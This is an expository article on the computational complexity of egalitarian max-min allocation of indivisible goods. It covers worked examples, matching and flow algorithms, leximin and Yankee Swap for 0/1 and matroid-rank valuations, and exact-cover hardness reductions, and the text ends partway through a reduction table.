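# The computational complexity of maximising egalitarian welfare when allocating indivisible goods

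## The allocation problem and the terms needed to classify it

Egalitarian allocation of indivisible goods means dividing a set of objects, each of which goes whole to one recipient, so that the recipient who ends up with least has as much as possible. *Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores* (Mishra, Padala and Gujar, 2023) gives dividing an inheritance and distributing delivery orders among drivers as typical settings for fair division problems like this one. The problem's computational complexity is how the work a computer needs to find the best division grows with the numbers of recipients and objects. Some versions have fast exact methods, while others have none unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. A small change in the permitted values can change which group a version belongs to.

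### Instances, allocations and welfare

An instance consists of n agents, m items and a table giving the value v(i, j) that each agent i puts on each item j. An allocation divides all the items into n bundles, one for each agent, and a bundle may be empty.

An agent's valuation assigns a value to every bundle of items. The standard assumption is that valuations are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items. Additivity ignores that a left shoe is worth little without the right one, but it keeps the input short. With 30 items, as Mishra and colleagues point out, an agent who valued every bundle separately would have to report more than a billion numbers, while an agent with an additive valuation reports only 30. A good is an item that nobody values below zero, and a chore is an item that nobody values above zero. Unless the text mentions chores, all items are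 goods and all values are whole numbers. Assuming whole numbers loses no generality, because multiplying fractional values by a common denominator does not change which allocation is best.

Two ways of scoring an allocation matter most. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles. Egalitarian welfare is the smallest of those values:

EW = min over all agents i of (the sum of v(i, j) over the items j that i receives)

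Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, uses an example with two agents to show that the sum and the minimum of the agents' values can rank outcomes differently. Values of 101 and 0 have a larger sum than 50 and 50, but a smaller minimum. A third measure, Nash welfare, is the product of the agents' values. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Computational Complexity of Max-Min Allocation with Ternary Valuations*, note that the product is generally not a meaningful measure of welfare when some values are negative, whereas the minimum still is.

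### A worked example

Three agents, A, B and C, share four items, w, x, y and z.

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If each item goes to whoever values it most, C gets w and z, A gets x, and B gets y. The total value is 13, the largest possible, but B receives only 2. Moving z from C to B lowers the total by one, because C values z at 3 and B values it at 2, but raises the smallest value anyone receives to 3.

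| A gets | B gets | C gets | Values of A, B, C | Total | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | w, z | 3, 2, 8 | 13 | 2 |
| x | y, z | w | 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 |
| x | w, y | z | 3, 6, 3 | 12 | 3 |
| x, y | w | z | 4, 4, 3 | 11 | 3 |
| x | w | y, z | 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 3 |

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 allocations, and only the last four in the table give everyone at least 3.

No allocation gives everyone 4. Item w is worth at least 4 to each agent, but only one agent can have it. The other two must reach 4 with x, y and z. None of these is worth more than 3 to any agent, so each of the two needs a pair. The only pair that reaches 4 is {x, y} for A, {y, z} for B and {x, z} for C. Any two of these pairs share an item, so no two agents can both get theirs. The egalitarian optimum is therefore 3. Hardness proofs that start from exact cover problems use the same kind of overlap on a large scale.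 Each bundle would satisfy an agent, but so many bundles overlap that it is hard to find compatible ones quickly.

The total is easy to maximise because each item adds its holder's value for it, regardless of where the other items go. It is therefore enough to pick the largest entry in each of the m columns, a solution that Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna (2009) call trivial in *On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness*. The minimum cannot be maximised item by item, because the effect of an item depends on what its holder and everyone else already have. In the example, for everyone to reach 3, z has to go to B if C holds w, and to C if B holds w. No rule based on the column for z alone gets both cases right.

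Both scores also assume that a unit of value means the same for every agent. If B doubled every reported value, B's row would become 8, 0, 4, 4, and allocating x and y to A, z to B and w to C would give everyone at least 4. The optimum would rise to 4 even though B's relative preferences had not changed. Endriss doubts that it is always reasonable to compare the intensity of preferences between people, but uses numerical values because they are technically convenient.

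### The threshold question

Complexity theory classifies problems mainly through yes-or-no questions. The threshold question is the yes-or-no form of the egalitarian problem: given a number T, does some allocation give every agent at least T? For the table above, the answer is yes at T = 3 and no at T = 4.

A method that answers this question can also find the optimum by binary search, and Vu and colleagues use this when they prove cases easy. No agent can get more than the whole set of items, so the optimum is at most the smallest row sum. The rows of the example sum to 8, 8 and 9, so the optimum is between 0 and 8. The answer is no at T = 4, yes at T = 2 and yes at T = 3, so the optimum is 3. Each answer halves the range, so the number of questions grows with the number of digits in the row sums, and a range of a million takes about twenty questions.

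The same method can also find the allocation. To test whether A can receive w, we set the value of w to zero for B and C and ask again whether an egalitarian welfare of 3 is achievable. It is not, but it is achievable with w reserved for B, so B keeps w and we move on to x. The example ends with {x, y} for A, {w} for B and {z} for C, after at most one question per agent-item pair.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some such algorithm answers. NP is the class of questions whose yes-answers have a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. The threshold question is in NP because an allocation that meets the threshold is such a proof. Checking it takes at most m additions to total the agents' bundles, plus a comparison of each total with T. Finding such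 an allocation by trying them all means going through n^m possibilities, which is 10^50 for ten agents and fifty items. No comparably short proof is known for no-answers in general, and the argument against T = 4 above was short only because the example is small.

### Terms for hardness and approximation

A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for the second problem would then solve the first as well, so reducing a known hard problem to a new one shows that the new one is also hard. For instance, a list of numbers splits into two parts with equal sums exactly when two agents who both value the goods at those numbers can each get half of the total value. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also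 in NP. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Some problems, such as dividing items between two identical agents, are NP-hard only because their inputs may contain very large numbers. A twenty-digit value takes little space to write down, but an algorithm that steps through every possible sum up to that value would take far too long. The same algorithm is fast when the values are small. A strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even when every number in the input is at most a fixed power of the number of agents and items, because the difficulty comes from choosing which items to bundle together.

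When finding an optimal allocation is intractable, the next aim is an algorithm with a guaranteed approximation factor. An algorithm has approximation factor r ≥ 1 if the egalitarian welfare it achieves is always at least 1/r of the optimum. Some authors use the fraction instead, so their 1/4-approximation has a factor of 4. The factor may be constant or grow with the number of agents or items.

A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, provides for every fixed error ε > 0 a polynomial-time algorithm with factor 1 + ε. Its running time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. For example, a time of m^(1/ε) is allowed, which is m^100 at an error of one per cent. A fully polynomial scheme, or FPTAS, must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε. Strong NP-hardness means that the problem remains NP-hard even when the values are whole numbers bounded by a polynomial in the input size, and this rules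 out an FPTAS for the egalitarian problem unless P = NP. With such values, the optimum is at most some V that is also polynomial in the input size. An FPTAS run with ε = 1/V would take polynomial time and return an allocation less than 1 below the optimum, which must be optimal because the values are whole numbers. A strongly NP-hard problem may still have a PTAS. Gálvez, Soto and Verschae (2016) note in *Symmetry exploitation for Online Machine Covering with Bounded Migration* that this is true of the case in which all agents have the same values.

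APX-hardness is a stronger property that also rules out a PTAS unless P = NP, but it does not rule out a constant-factor approximation. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) reports that maximising Nash welfare under additive valuations is APX-hard (Lee) but has a constant-factor approximation algorithm (Cole and Gkatzelis).

Proofs that a good approximation is impossible usually work by creating a gap. Suppose that a reduction turns each instance of some NP-complete problem into a table of values such that everyone can get 2 if the answer is yes, and somebody always gets 1 or less if it is no. In the yes-case, an algorithm with factor 1.9 returns an allocation worth at least 2/1.9 to everyone, which is more than 1. In the no-case, no allocation gives everyone more than 1. Checking whether everyone gets more than 1 therefore solves the NP-complete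 problem. The same argument works for any factor below 2, so no polynomial-time algorithm with such a factor exists unless P = NP.

If all values are whole numbers and the optimum is below a threshold T, it is at most T − 1. A reduction proving that it is hard to decide whether the optimum reaches one fixed T therefore rules out every approximation factor below T/(T − 1). This bound is 2 at T = 2 and 3/2 at T = 3, but barely above 1 when T is in the millions, so a hardness proof with a smaller threshold gives a stronger limit on approximation.

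### Early history

The problem first appeared in scheduling. Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston (1982), in *Scheduling to Maximize the Minimum Processor Finish Time in a Multiprocessor System*, studied how to assign independent tasks to identical processors so that the first processor to finish does so as late as possible. Processors correspond to agents, tasks to items and running times to values. Each task takes equally long on every processor, so all the agents have the same row in the table. The objective suits maintenance, because a machine that needs several parts working at once, each with its own stock of spares, stops when the first stock runs out. Its running time is therefore the smallest of several sums. *Machine Covering in the Random-Order Model* (2021) mentions aircraft engine maintenance as an application.

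Demko and Hill (1988) introduced agents who value the same objects differently, and looked for equitable ways to distribute m indivisible objects among n people without outside judges or side-payments. They gave bounds on the smallest share and a practical method for finding an optimal lottery. In the worked example, a coin toss between the allocation worth 3, 4, 5 to A, B and C and the one worth 4, 4, 3 gives expected values of 3.5, 4 and 4. The smallest expected value is therefore 3.5, compared with 3 under the best fixed allocation, although the worst-off agent still ends up with 3 whichever way the coin lands. Randomising also makes the computation easy. A half chance of an item counts the same as half the item, so the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

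Computer scientists took up the version without lotteries in 2005. Chakrabarty and colleagues credit Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani with the first non-trivial approximation algorithm for arbitrary additive values, which has a factor of m − n + 1, and with the proof that no factor below 2 is possible unless P = NP. Also in 2005, Daniel Golovin studied tables with "big" and "small" goods, in which a small good is worth 0 or 1 to an agent and a big one 0 or some larger number x. His algorithm's factor grows with the square root of the number of agents. Many authors, including Chakrabarty and colleagues, write m for the agents and n for the items, the reverse of the notation here.

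*The Santa Claus Problem* (Bansal and Sviridenko, 2006) gave the problem its popular name, picturing Santa distributing presents so that the least lucky child is as happy as possible. The paper defined the problem for arbitrary values, but its main algorithm was for tables in which each present has one fixed value, and a child values it either at that amount or at zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues, and later Vu and colleagues, reserve "Santa Claus problem" for this case of fixed item values, while others use it for the general problem. The distinction matters because constant-factor algorithms exist for fixed item values, but none is known for arbitrary additive values. The worked example belongs to the general problem, because w is worth 4 to A and B but 5 to C.

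## Cases solved by matching and network flow

The threshold question can be answered quickly if each agent may receive only one item and the other items are left unallocated. An agent then reaches T exactly when its item is acceptable, meaning worth at least T to that agent, so for a fixed T the answer depends only on which agent-item pairs are acceptable.

### One item per agent

Draw the agents on one side and the items on the other, with an edge between the two members of each acceptable pair. A matching is a set of edges in which no agent and no item appears twice. A matching that covers every agent is the same thing as an allocation in which everyone gets one item worth at least T. Ferraioli, Gourvès and Monnot (2014), in *On Regular and Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, identify the search for the best T with bottleneck matching, a matching problem in which only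 the worst edge counts. It has a simple algorithm:

1. Sort the distinct values in the table.
2. Set T to the middle value and keep only the pairs worth at least T.
3. Search for a matching that covers every agent.
4. If there is one, repeat with the larger values. If not, repeat with the smaller ones.

The optimum is the value of some pair, so no T outside the table needs testing.

In the earlier example with agents A, B and C and items w, x, y and z, the acceptable items are:

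| | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | w, x | w |
| B | w | w |
| C | w, z | w |

At T = 4 all three agents accept only w, so no matching covers them. At T = 3 the matching gives x to A, w to B and z to C, and leaves y unassigned. The optimum is therefore 3, which is also the optimum when agents may receive more than one item.

The search for a matching adds one agent at a time. Suppose A has w, and B accepts only w. B takes w from A, and A moves to x, which is free. A chain like this, from an agent without an item to a free item, is called an augmenting path, and it raises the number of matched agents by one. If no augmenting path starts at some unmatched agent, then that agent and everyone a chain from it can reach already hold every item that any of them accepts. This group has one more agent than it has items, so no matching can cover everyone and the search can stop. Each of the n searches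 crosses each edge at most once, so a test takes on the order of n²m steps.

With exactly as many items as agents, the same algorithm solves the unrestricted problem, because giving one agent two items would leave another with none and make the smallest value 0. However, Ferraioli and colleagues prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard if every agent must receive exactly two items rather than at most one.

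### Items worth 0 or 1

The problem remains tractable for bundles of any size if every value is 0 or 1. To reach T, an agent can receive any T items that it values at 1.

A flow network consists of points and one-way edges between them, each with a capacity. A flow sends units from a source to a sink without exceeding any capacity, and at every other point as many units leave as arrive. The network for threshold T has

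- an edge of capacity T from the source to each agent,
- an edge of capacity 1 from each agent to each item the agent likes,
- an edge of capacity 1 from each item to the sink.

Every agent can receive at least T liked items if and only if the maximum flow is nT. If an allocation achieves this, we can send T units of flow through each agent, one to each of T liked items that the agent holds. This fills every edge out of the source, and no item receives more than one unit because each item has at most one holder.

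Conversely, suppose a flow of nT exists. The edges out of the source have a total capacity of nT, so every agent receives exactly T units. Because all capacities are whole numbers, the standard algorithms find a flow of this size with a whole number of units on every edge. In that flow, each agent sends its units to T different liked items, and each item receives a unit from at most one agent. Giving each item to the agent that sends it a unit, and the remaining items to anyone, produces the allocation.

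The standard algorithms also use augmenting paths, each adding one unit of flow. The flow is at most m units and the network has roughly nm edges, so one test takes on the order of nm² steps. T cannot exceed m/n, and a binary search up to that limit finds the optimum.

Here is an example with four agents and eight items:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
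| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At T = 1 a flow of 4 exists, for instance through items 1, 4, 6 and 7. At T = 2 the flow would have to be 8, but the maximum is 7, because C and D need four items between them and like only three (6, 7 and 8). The optimum is therefore 1, even though there are enough items overall and every agent likes at least two.

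A group of agents who like too few items between them is the only possible obstacle. This follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem, by which the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the source from the sink. For a group S of agents, let N(S) be the set of items that at least one of them likes. One way to separate source from sink is to remove the source edges of all agents outside S and the sink edges of all items in N(S), a total capacity of T(n − |S|) + |N(S)|. Some cut of this form is always among the smallest, and its capacity is below nT exactly when |N(S)| < T|S|. It follows that

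optimum = the smallest value of |N(S)| / |S| over all non-empty groups S, rounded down.

For the group {C, D} the ratio is 3/2, which rounds down to 1. A no-answer to the threshold question therefore has a short proof here, which is a group with too few items.

The test still works if each agent i values every item it likes at its own constant w_i. Agent i then needs T/w_i items, rounded up, and this number replaces T as the capacity of the edge from the source to i. By the same argument as before, the threshold is achievable exactly when the maximum flow equals the sum of these needs. Suppose that A, B, C and D value their liked items at 1, 2, 3 and 5. At T = 3 they need 3, 2, 1 and 1 items, and a flow of 7 exists: A takes items 1, 2 and 3, B takes 4 and 5, C takes 6 and D takes 8. At T = 4 they need 4, 2, 2 and 1, a total of nine items when there are only eight, so the optimum is 3. Cousins,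 Viswanathan and Zick (2023) point out in *Dividing Good and Better Items Among Agents with Bivalued Submodular Valuations* that if the constant is the same for everyone, dividing by it gives a 0/1 table.

An agent's value need not be proportional to the number of liked items it receives. If the value depends only on that number and never falls as it rises, the agent needs the smallest number that brings the value to at least T. For example, an agent may have no use for more than three items. If T exceeds the value of three items to that agent, no number is enough.

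### Leximin for 0/1 values

Egalitarian welfare depends only on the smallest value any agent receives. In the example, the shortage for C and D holds the optimum at 1, so giving A items 1 to 5 and everyone else one item is optimal. However, B could have more without leaving C or D with less. The leximin objective avoids this by maximising the smallest value, then the second smallest, and so on.

For 0/1 values, a leximin allocation can be found by moving items between agents. The algorithm first gives each item to an agent who likes it and sets aside items that nobody likes, so each agent's value is the number of items they hold. It then draws an arrow from agent u to agent v if u holds an item that v likes. Moving one item along each arrow of a path takes one item from the first agent, gives one to the last, and leaves everyone else's total unchanged. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in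 *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, call a path critical if its first agent holds at least two more items than its last. The algorithm finds a critical path, moves items along it, and repeats until no critical path is left.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Sorted values | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 5 |
| A gives 4 to B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 7 | 8 | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 8 |
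| A gives 5 to B, B gives 6 to C | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 12 |

A still has two more items than D in the last row, but nobody else likes 1, 2 or 3, so no path leaves A and the algorithm stops.

The procedure always stops, because each move lowers the sum of the squares of the agents' item counts. If the first agent holds a items and the last holds b, with a ≥ b + 2, the sum falls by 2(a − b) − 2, which is at least 2. The sum starts at no more than m², so there are at most m²/2 moves. In *Greedy Algorithms for Maximizing Nash Social Welfare*, Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2018) always choose the pair of agents whose path raises the product of the agents' values most, and prove that 2m(n + 1) ln(nm) moves are then enough. For 10 agents and 10,000 items, their bound is about 2.5 million moves, while the sum-of-squares bound is 50 million.

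It remains to show that the final allocation, X, is the best overall and not merely one that no single move can improve. Let Y be a leximin allocation, again without the items nobody likes. For every item that agent u holds in X and a different agent v holds in Y, draw an arrow from u to v. As Barman and colleagues show, these arrows split into closed loops and paths, and each path runs from an agent who holds more in X than in Y to one who holds fewer. If there are no paths, everyone has the same number of items in X and Y. Otherwise, take a path from u to v and write x_u for the number of items u holds in X, y_u for the number in Y, and likewise for v. Then

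y_u + 1 ≤ x_u ≤ x_v + 1 ≤ y_v ≤ y_u + 1.

Agent u holds more in X than in Y, so y_u + 1 ≤ x_u, and v holds more in Y than in X, so x_v + 1 ≤ y_v. The path from u to v is also a path in X, because every agent on it likes the item it would receive. X has no critical path, so x_u ≤ x_v + 1. The reversed path, from v to u, is a path in Y. It cannot be critical, because moving items along a critical path would improve Y in the leximin order, so y_v ≤ y_u + 1. Together these inequalities give the chain y_u + 1 ≤ x_u ≤ x_v + 1 ≤ y_v ≤ y_u + 1.

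The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all five quantities are equal. Hence x_u = y_v and x_v = y_u, so the two agents swap their numbers of items between X and Y. The equalities also imply that u has exactly one more item in X than in Y, so no other path starts at u, and by the same reasoning no other path ends at v. The sorted list of values is therefore the same in both allocations, so X is leximin too.

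The same argument covers the product of the agents' values. A move along a critical path replaces a × b by (a − 1)(b + 1), which is larger by a − b − 1. An allocation with the largest product therefore has no critical path, so it is leximin, and all leximin allocations have the same product. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2020) state in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that under 0/1 values, the leximin allocations are exactly those that maximise the product. If some agents must get nothing, the product rule first maximises the number of agents who get something, then the product of their values. As Brandl and colleagues note, the equivalence extends to every rule that maximises the sum of f(value) over the agents, where f is strictly concave, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before.

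A leximin allocation also maximises utilitarian welfare, because each liked good adds 1 to the total whichever of the agents who like it receives it. The converse is false. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, one agent likes goods 1 to 4 and the other likes goods 3 to 8. Giving the first agent goods 1 and 2 and the second agent the other six yields the maximum total of 8, and neither agent prefers the other's bundle. The smallest value is 2, but giving the first agent goods 1 to 4 and the second agent goods 5 to 8 raises it to 4.

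The equivalence also allows a different algorithm. Barman and colleagues report that Darmann and Schauer had earlier maximised the product by reducing the problem to minimum-cost flow, in which each unit sent along an edge has a cost. Such a reduction can also minimise the sum of squares. It replaces the single edge from the source to each agent with m edges of capacity 1, with costs 1, 3, 5 and so on. An agent who receives k items then adds 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k² to the total cost, so the lowest-cost flow that places every liked item minimises the sum of squares and gives a leximin allocation.

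Leximin allocations may differ in who gets the larger share. Halpern and colleagues break such ties in favour of agents earlier in a fixed order, which takes at most n more moves. They prove that no group of agents can then all gain by misreporting which items they like, provided the rule discards items that nobody reports liking. Brandl and colleagues note that if every item must go to somebody, no version of the rule prevents agents from gaining by misreporting.

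### Matroid-rank valuations

Path arguments also work for some non-additive valuations, such as matroid-rank valuations. Under such a valuation, the empty bundle has value 0, adding an item raises a bundle's value by 0 or 1, and an item never adds more to a bundle than to a subset of that bundle.

*Multilevel Fair Allocation with Matroid-Rank Preferences* (Lucet, Benabbou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of allocating offices to a research group. The group's value for a set of offices is the largest number of members who can each have a different office they find acceptable. Suppose the group has two members, one who accepts offices a and b and one who accepts only c. Then {a} and {b} are each worth 1, and {a, b} is also worth 1 because only one member accepts either office. The pair {a, c} is worth 2.

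Course allocation is another common application, but timetables do not always produce matroid-rank valuations. *Yankee Swap* (Viswanathan and Zick, 2022) assumes that a student who wants as many non-clashing classes as possible has such a valuation. This is correct if classes fall into fixed time slots, but it fails for a long class x that overlaps two short classes y and z. With x alone the student can attend one class, and adding z still leaves one. Adding z to {x, y} raises the number from one to two, so z adds more to the larger bundle, which violates the condition of diminishing returns (submodularity) that matroid-rank valuations satisfy. Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, describe students' preferences as submodular or nearly so, and remark that their university's schedule is standardised enough to make clashes tractable.

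An agent fully uses a bundle if its value equals the number of items in it. In the example, the group fully uses {a, c} but not {a, b}. If an agent fully uses a bundle, it also fully uses every part of that bundle. If it fully uses two bundles of different sizes, some item from the larger one can be added to the smaller one so that the agent fully uses the result. The empty bundle is also fully used, so each agent's fully used bundles form a matroid, which is a family of sets with these three properties. The value of any bundle is the size of its largest fully used part.

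Matroid partition replaces the flow test. It finds the largest set of items that can be divided among the agents so that each agent's value for its share equals the number of items in it. The test for a threshold T caps every agent's value at T, which leaves it a matroid-rank valuation. Every agent can reach a value of T if and only if the best partition for the capped valuations contains nT items. By a standard theorem on unions of matroids, the size of the best partition is the smallest value, over all sets R of items, of the number of items outside R plus the sum of the agents' capped values for R. A failed test therefore again has a short proof, namely a set R for which this total is less than nT. In the table above with T = 2, the set R = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} gives 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 7, the same as the maximum flow.

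A full description of a matroid-rank valuation may be too long to write down, so algorithms query the value of one bundle for one agent at a time. An algorithm in *Faster Matroid Partition Algorithms* (2023) needs about (m + n)√m such queries, up to logarithmic factors, and searching for the best T adds another logarithmic factor. If a query reveals only whether the agent fully uses the bundle, the bound rises to about nm√m. Matroid intersection, which finds the largest set that belongs to two matroids at once, also works but is slower because it handles all nm agent-item pairs instead of the m items. Viswanathan and Zick give a running time on the order of n²m^(3/2)(m + τ) log(nm) for this approach, where τ is the time for one value query.

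### Yankee Swap

Viswanathan and Zick's own algorithm finds a leximin allocation without calling on a general matroid algorithm. They named it after a party game in which players may take each other's presents. All items start in a common pile, all agents start as players, and the agents have a fixed order of priority. The algorithm repeats the following steps until no players are left:

1. Choose the player with the lowest value, and in a tie the one with the highest priority.
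2. Look for a transfer path, in which this player takes a useful item from the pile or from another agent, who makes up the loss in the same way, and so on until someone takes an item from the pile.
3. If there is a transfer path, carry it out. The chosen player's value rises by 1 and all other values stay the same.
4. If there is none, the player leaves the game and keeps the items held at that point.

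In the table above, with priority from A to D, suppose that A takes item 4, B takes 5, C takes 7 and D takes 8. In the next round A takes 1 and B takes 6. C likes only 6, 7 and 8, and none of these is left in the pile, so C takes 6 from B, B takes 4 from A, and A takes 2 from the pile. D cannot gain an item, because D would have to take 7 from C, who has no replacement for it. D leaves with one item. A then takes 3, which empties the pile, and the other players leave. The result is 3, 2, 2 and 1, as before.

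With 0/1 values, a transfer path can be any chain of agents in which each likes the item they would receive. With matroid-rank valuations, whether an item is useful depends on what else its new holder has, so the search runs over items instead of agents. It uses a graph with an arrow from item g to item g′ if the holder of g could replace it with g′ without losing value. A transfer path is a shortest path in this graph from an item that would raise the chosen agent's value to an unallocated item.

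The path must be a shortest one, because two replacements that work separately may not work together. Suppose a student holds a Monday class a and a Tuesday class b, and that c and d are both at the same hour on Wednesday. The student can replace a with c or b with d, but doing both would leave two classes that clash. A shortest path cannot use both replacements, because the student could also replace a with d, so a direct arrow from a to d would skip the part of the path between them.

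An agent can safely leave for good because a leximin allocation, with ties broken by the same priorities, never gives that agent more than it has when it leaves. Let W be the allocation when agent i leaves, and suppose that such a leximin allocation Y gives i more. Viswanathan and Zick show that nobody has more items in W than in Y, since otherwise Y would not be the best allocation. We can therefore return items from the other agents in Y to the pile until each of them has as many as in W. In this reduced allocation, i has more than in W, the other agents have the same, and only the pile has less. The exchange property of matroids then guarantees a transfer path in W from i to the pile, which contradicts the fact that i left because there was no such path.

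The first agent to leave has the lowest value at that moment, and values never fall, so that agent's value is the egalitarian optimum. Anyone who wants only this number can stop the algorithm there. In the example, this happens when D leaves with one item.

Each round either moves one item out of the pile or removes a player, so there are at most m + n rounds. Most of the time in each round goes to finding the arrows between the items, and the total running time is on the order of m²(n + τ)(m + n). Viswanathan and Zick calculate that an earlier algorithm by Babaioff, Ezra and Feige takes on the order of n⁶m^(7/2)(m + τ) log(nm). Both are worst-case bounds, not measurements of speed in practice. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige also showed that, for matroid-rank valuations as for 0/1 values, some leximin allocation always maximises both the sum and the product of the values.

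Bissias and colleagues implemented Yankee Swap for course allocation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They surveyed computer science students there, obtained 700 usable responses covering 96 course sections, and tested the algorithm against three others on the schedule for autumn 2024. They sped it up by using the fact that a section consists of many identical seats.

### Needs that reduce to a count

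In all of these cases, fixing T turns each agent's need into a number of items: one under bottleneck assignment, T liked items for 0/1 values, ⌈T/w_i⌉ liked items when agent i values each liked item at w_i, and T items that each add one to the agent's value under a matroid-rank valuation. An agent in the middle of a path can give up one item, receive another, and be as well off as before, because acceptable items are interchangeable for additive agents and the exchange property allows such swaps for matroid-rank agents.

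This balance fails when an agent assigns different values to useful items. An agent who gives up an item worth 3 may need three items worth 1 in return, and a path that delivers one item at a time cannot supply them. Some of these cases can still be solved in polynomial time, and Cousins and colleagues have extended Yankee Swap to the values 1 and c for any whole number c. However, Fitzsimmons, Viswanathan and Zick (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* that the problem is APX-hard with three different non-negative values.

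The flow test still fails with larger capacities. Suppose two agents both value a single item at 2, and the edges to and from the item each have capacity 2. At T = 1 the maximum flow is 2, which equals nT, with one unit passing through each agent. But only one agent can receive the item, so the other gets nothing.

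## Proving hardness by reduction from exact cover

Matching and flow algorithms work when each agent needs only a certain number of interchangeable items. The problem becomes hard when agents can reach the threshold in two ways that do not combine, such as with three small items or with one large one. The simplest hardness proofs reduce from exact cover problems, where a set of elements must be covered by triples that do not overlap.

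### Exact cover and 3-dimensional matching

An instance of exact cover by 3-sets (X3C) consists of 3k elements and a list of t triples, each containing three of the elements. The question is whether some k of the triples together contain every element exactly once. Any k triples that do not overlap form an exact cover, because together they contain 3k elements.

Here are two instances with six elements and three triples, so k = 2:

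| | Triples | Exact cover |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-instance | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} |
| No-instance | {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 5, 6} | none |

The no-instance has no exact cover because any two of its triples overlap: {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share 3, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6} share 5, and {1, 2, 3} and {1, 5, 6} share 1.

Three triples are quick to check, but the number of ways to choose k triples out of t can grow exponentially. With 60 elements and 60 triples, there are about 4 × 10^15 ways to choose 20 triples. X3C is NP-complete. The usual reference is Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 book on NP-completeness, which *Optimizing over Serial Dictatorships* (2022) also cites. According to *Solving Woeginger's Hiking Problem* (2023), X3C stays hard even if every element lies in exactly three triples and no two triples share more than one element.

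In 3-dimensional matching (3DM), the elements come in three groups X, Y and Z of k elements each, and every triple takes one element from each group. The question is again whether k of the triples contain every element exactly once. For example, let k = 2 and take the triples

P = (x1, y1, z1), Q = (x1, y2, z2), R = (x2, y2, z2).

P and R do not overlap, so the answer is yes. If we replace R with R′ = (x2, y1, z2), the answer becomes no, because R′ shares y1 with P and z2 with Q, and P and Q share x1.

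3DM is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Every 3DM instance is also an X3C instance, so X3C is NP-hard too. The extra structure of 3DM can be useful in a reduction because every solution contains exactly one triple for each element of X.

### The pattern of the reductions

To reduce exact cover to the allocation problem, we create one agent for each of the t triples and one item for each element. An element item is worth more to the agents whose triples contain it than to anyone else. Given a cover of k triples, we give each corresponding agent the three items in its triple. This uses up all the element items and leaves t − k agents with nothing, so we add just enough filler items to satisfy them. If t < k, no exact cover exists and no construction is needed.

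The proof must show that an exact cover exists if and only if some allocation gives every agent at least T. Constructing the allocation from a cover is easy because we designed the items for that allocation. Proving that such an allocation implies a cover is harder because the proof has to deal with every allocation, including those in which agents mix element items with fillers.

A failed attempt shows the difficulty. Suppose element items are worth 1 to the agents whose triples contain them, there are 3(t − k) fillers worth 1 to everyone, and T = 3. An agent outside the cover would take three fillers. The yes-instance above works as intended, but in the no-instance agent {1, 2, 3} can take items 1, 2 and 3, agent {1, 5, 6} can take items 5 and 6 and one filler, and agent {3, 4, 5} can take item 4 and two fillers. Everyone has 3 although there is no exact cover. The reduction had to fail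 unless P = NP, because every value in it is 0 or 1 and the flow test solves such instances in polynomial time.

*Computing Efficient Envy-Free Partial Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025) uses this encoding for a different problem, in which no agent may prefer another's bundle. Agents whose sets belong to the cover get three element items, and the others get three dummy items of the same value. Guard agents prevent bundles that mix the two kinds of item. For instance, one type of guard values two particular element items and one dummy, and must not envy an agent who holds all three. Maximising egalitarian welfare does not require envy-freeness, so the item values themselves have to make mixed bundles useless.

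### Values 0, 1 and 3

A single large filler does this. Let each element item be worth 1 to the agents whose triples contain it and 0 to the others. Add t − k fillers, each worth 3 to everyone, and set T = 3. For the yes-instance, t − k = 1, so there is one filler f:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| {4, 5, 6} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
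| {1, 4, 5} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

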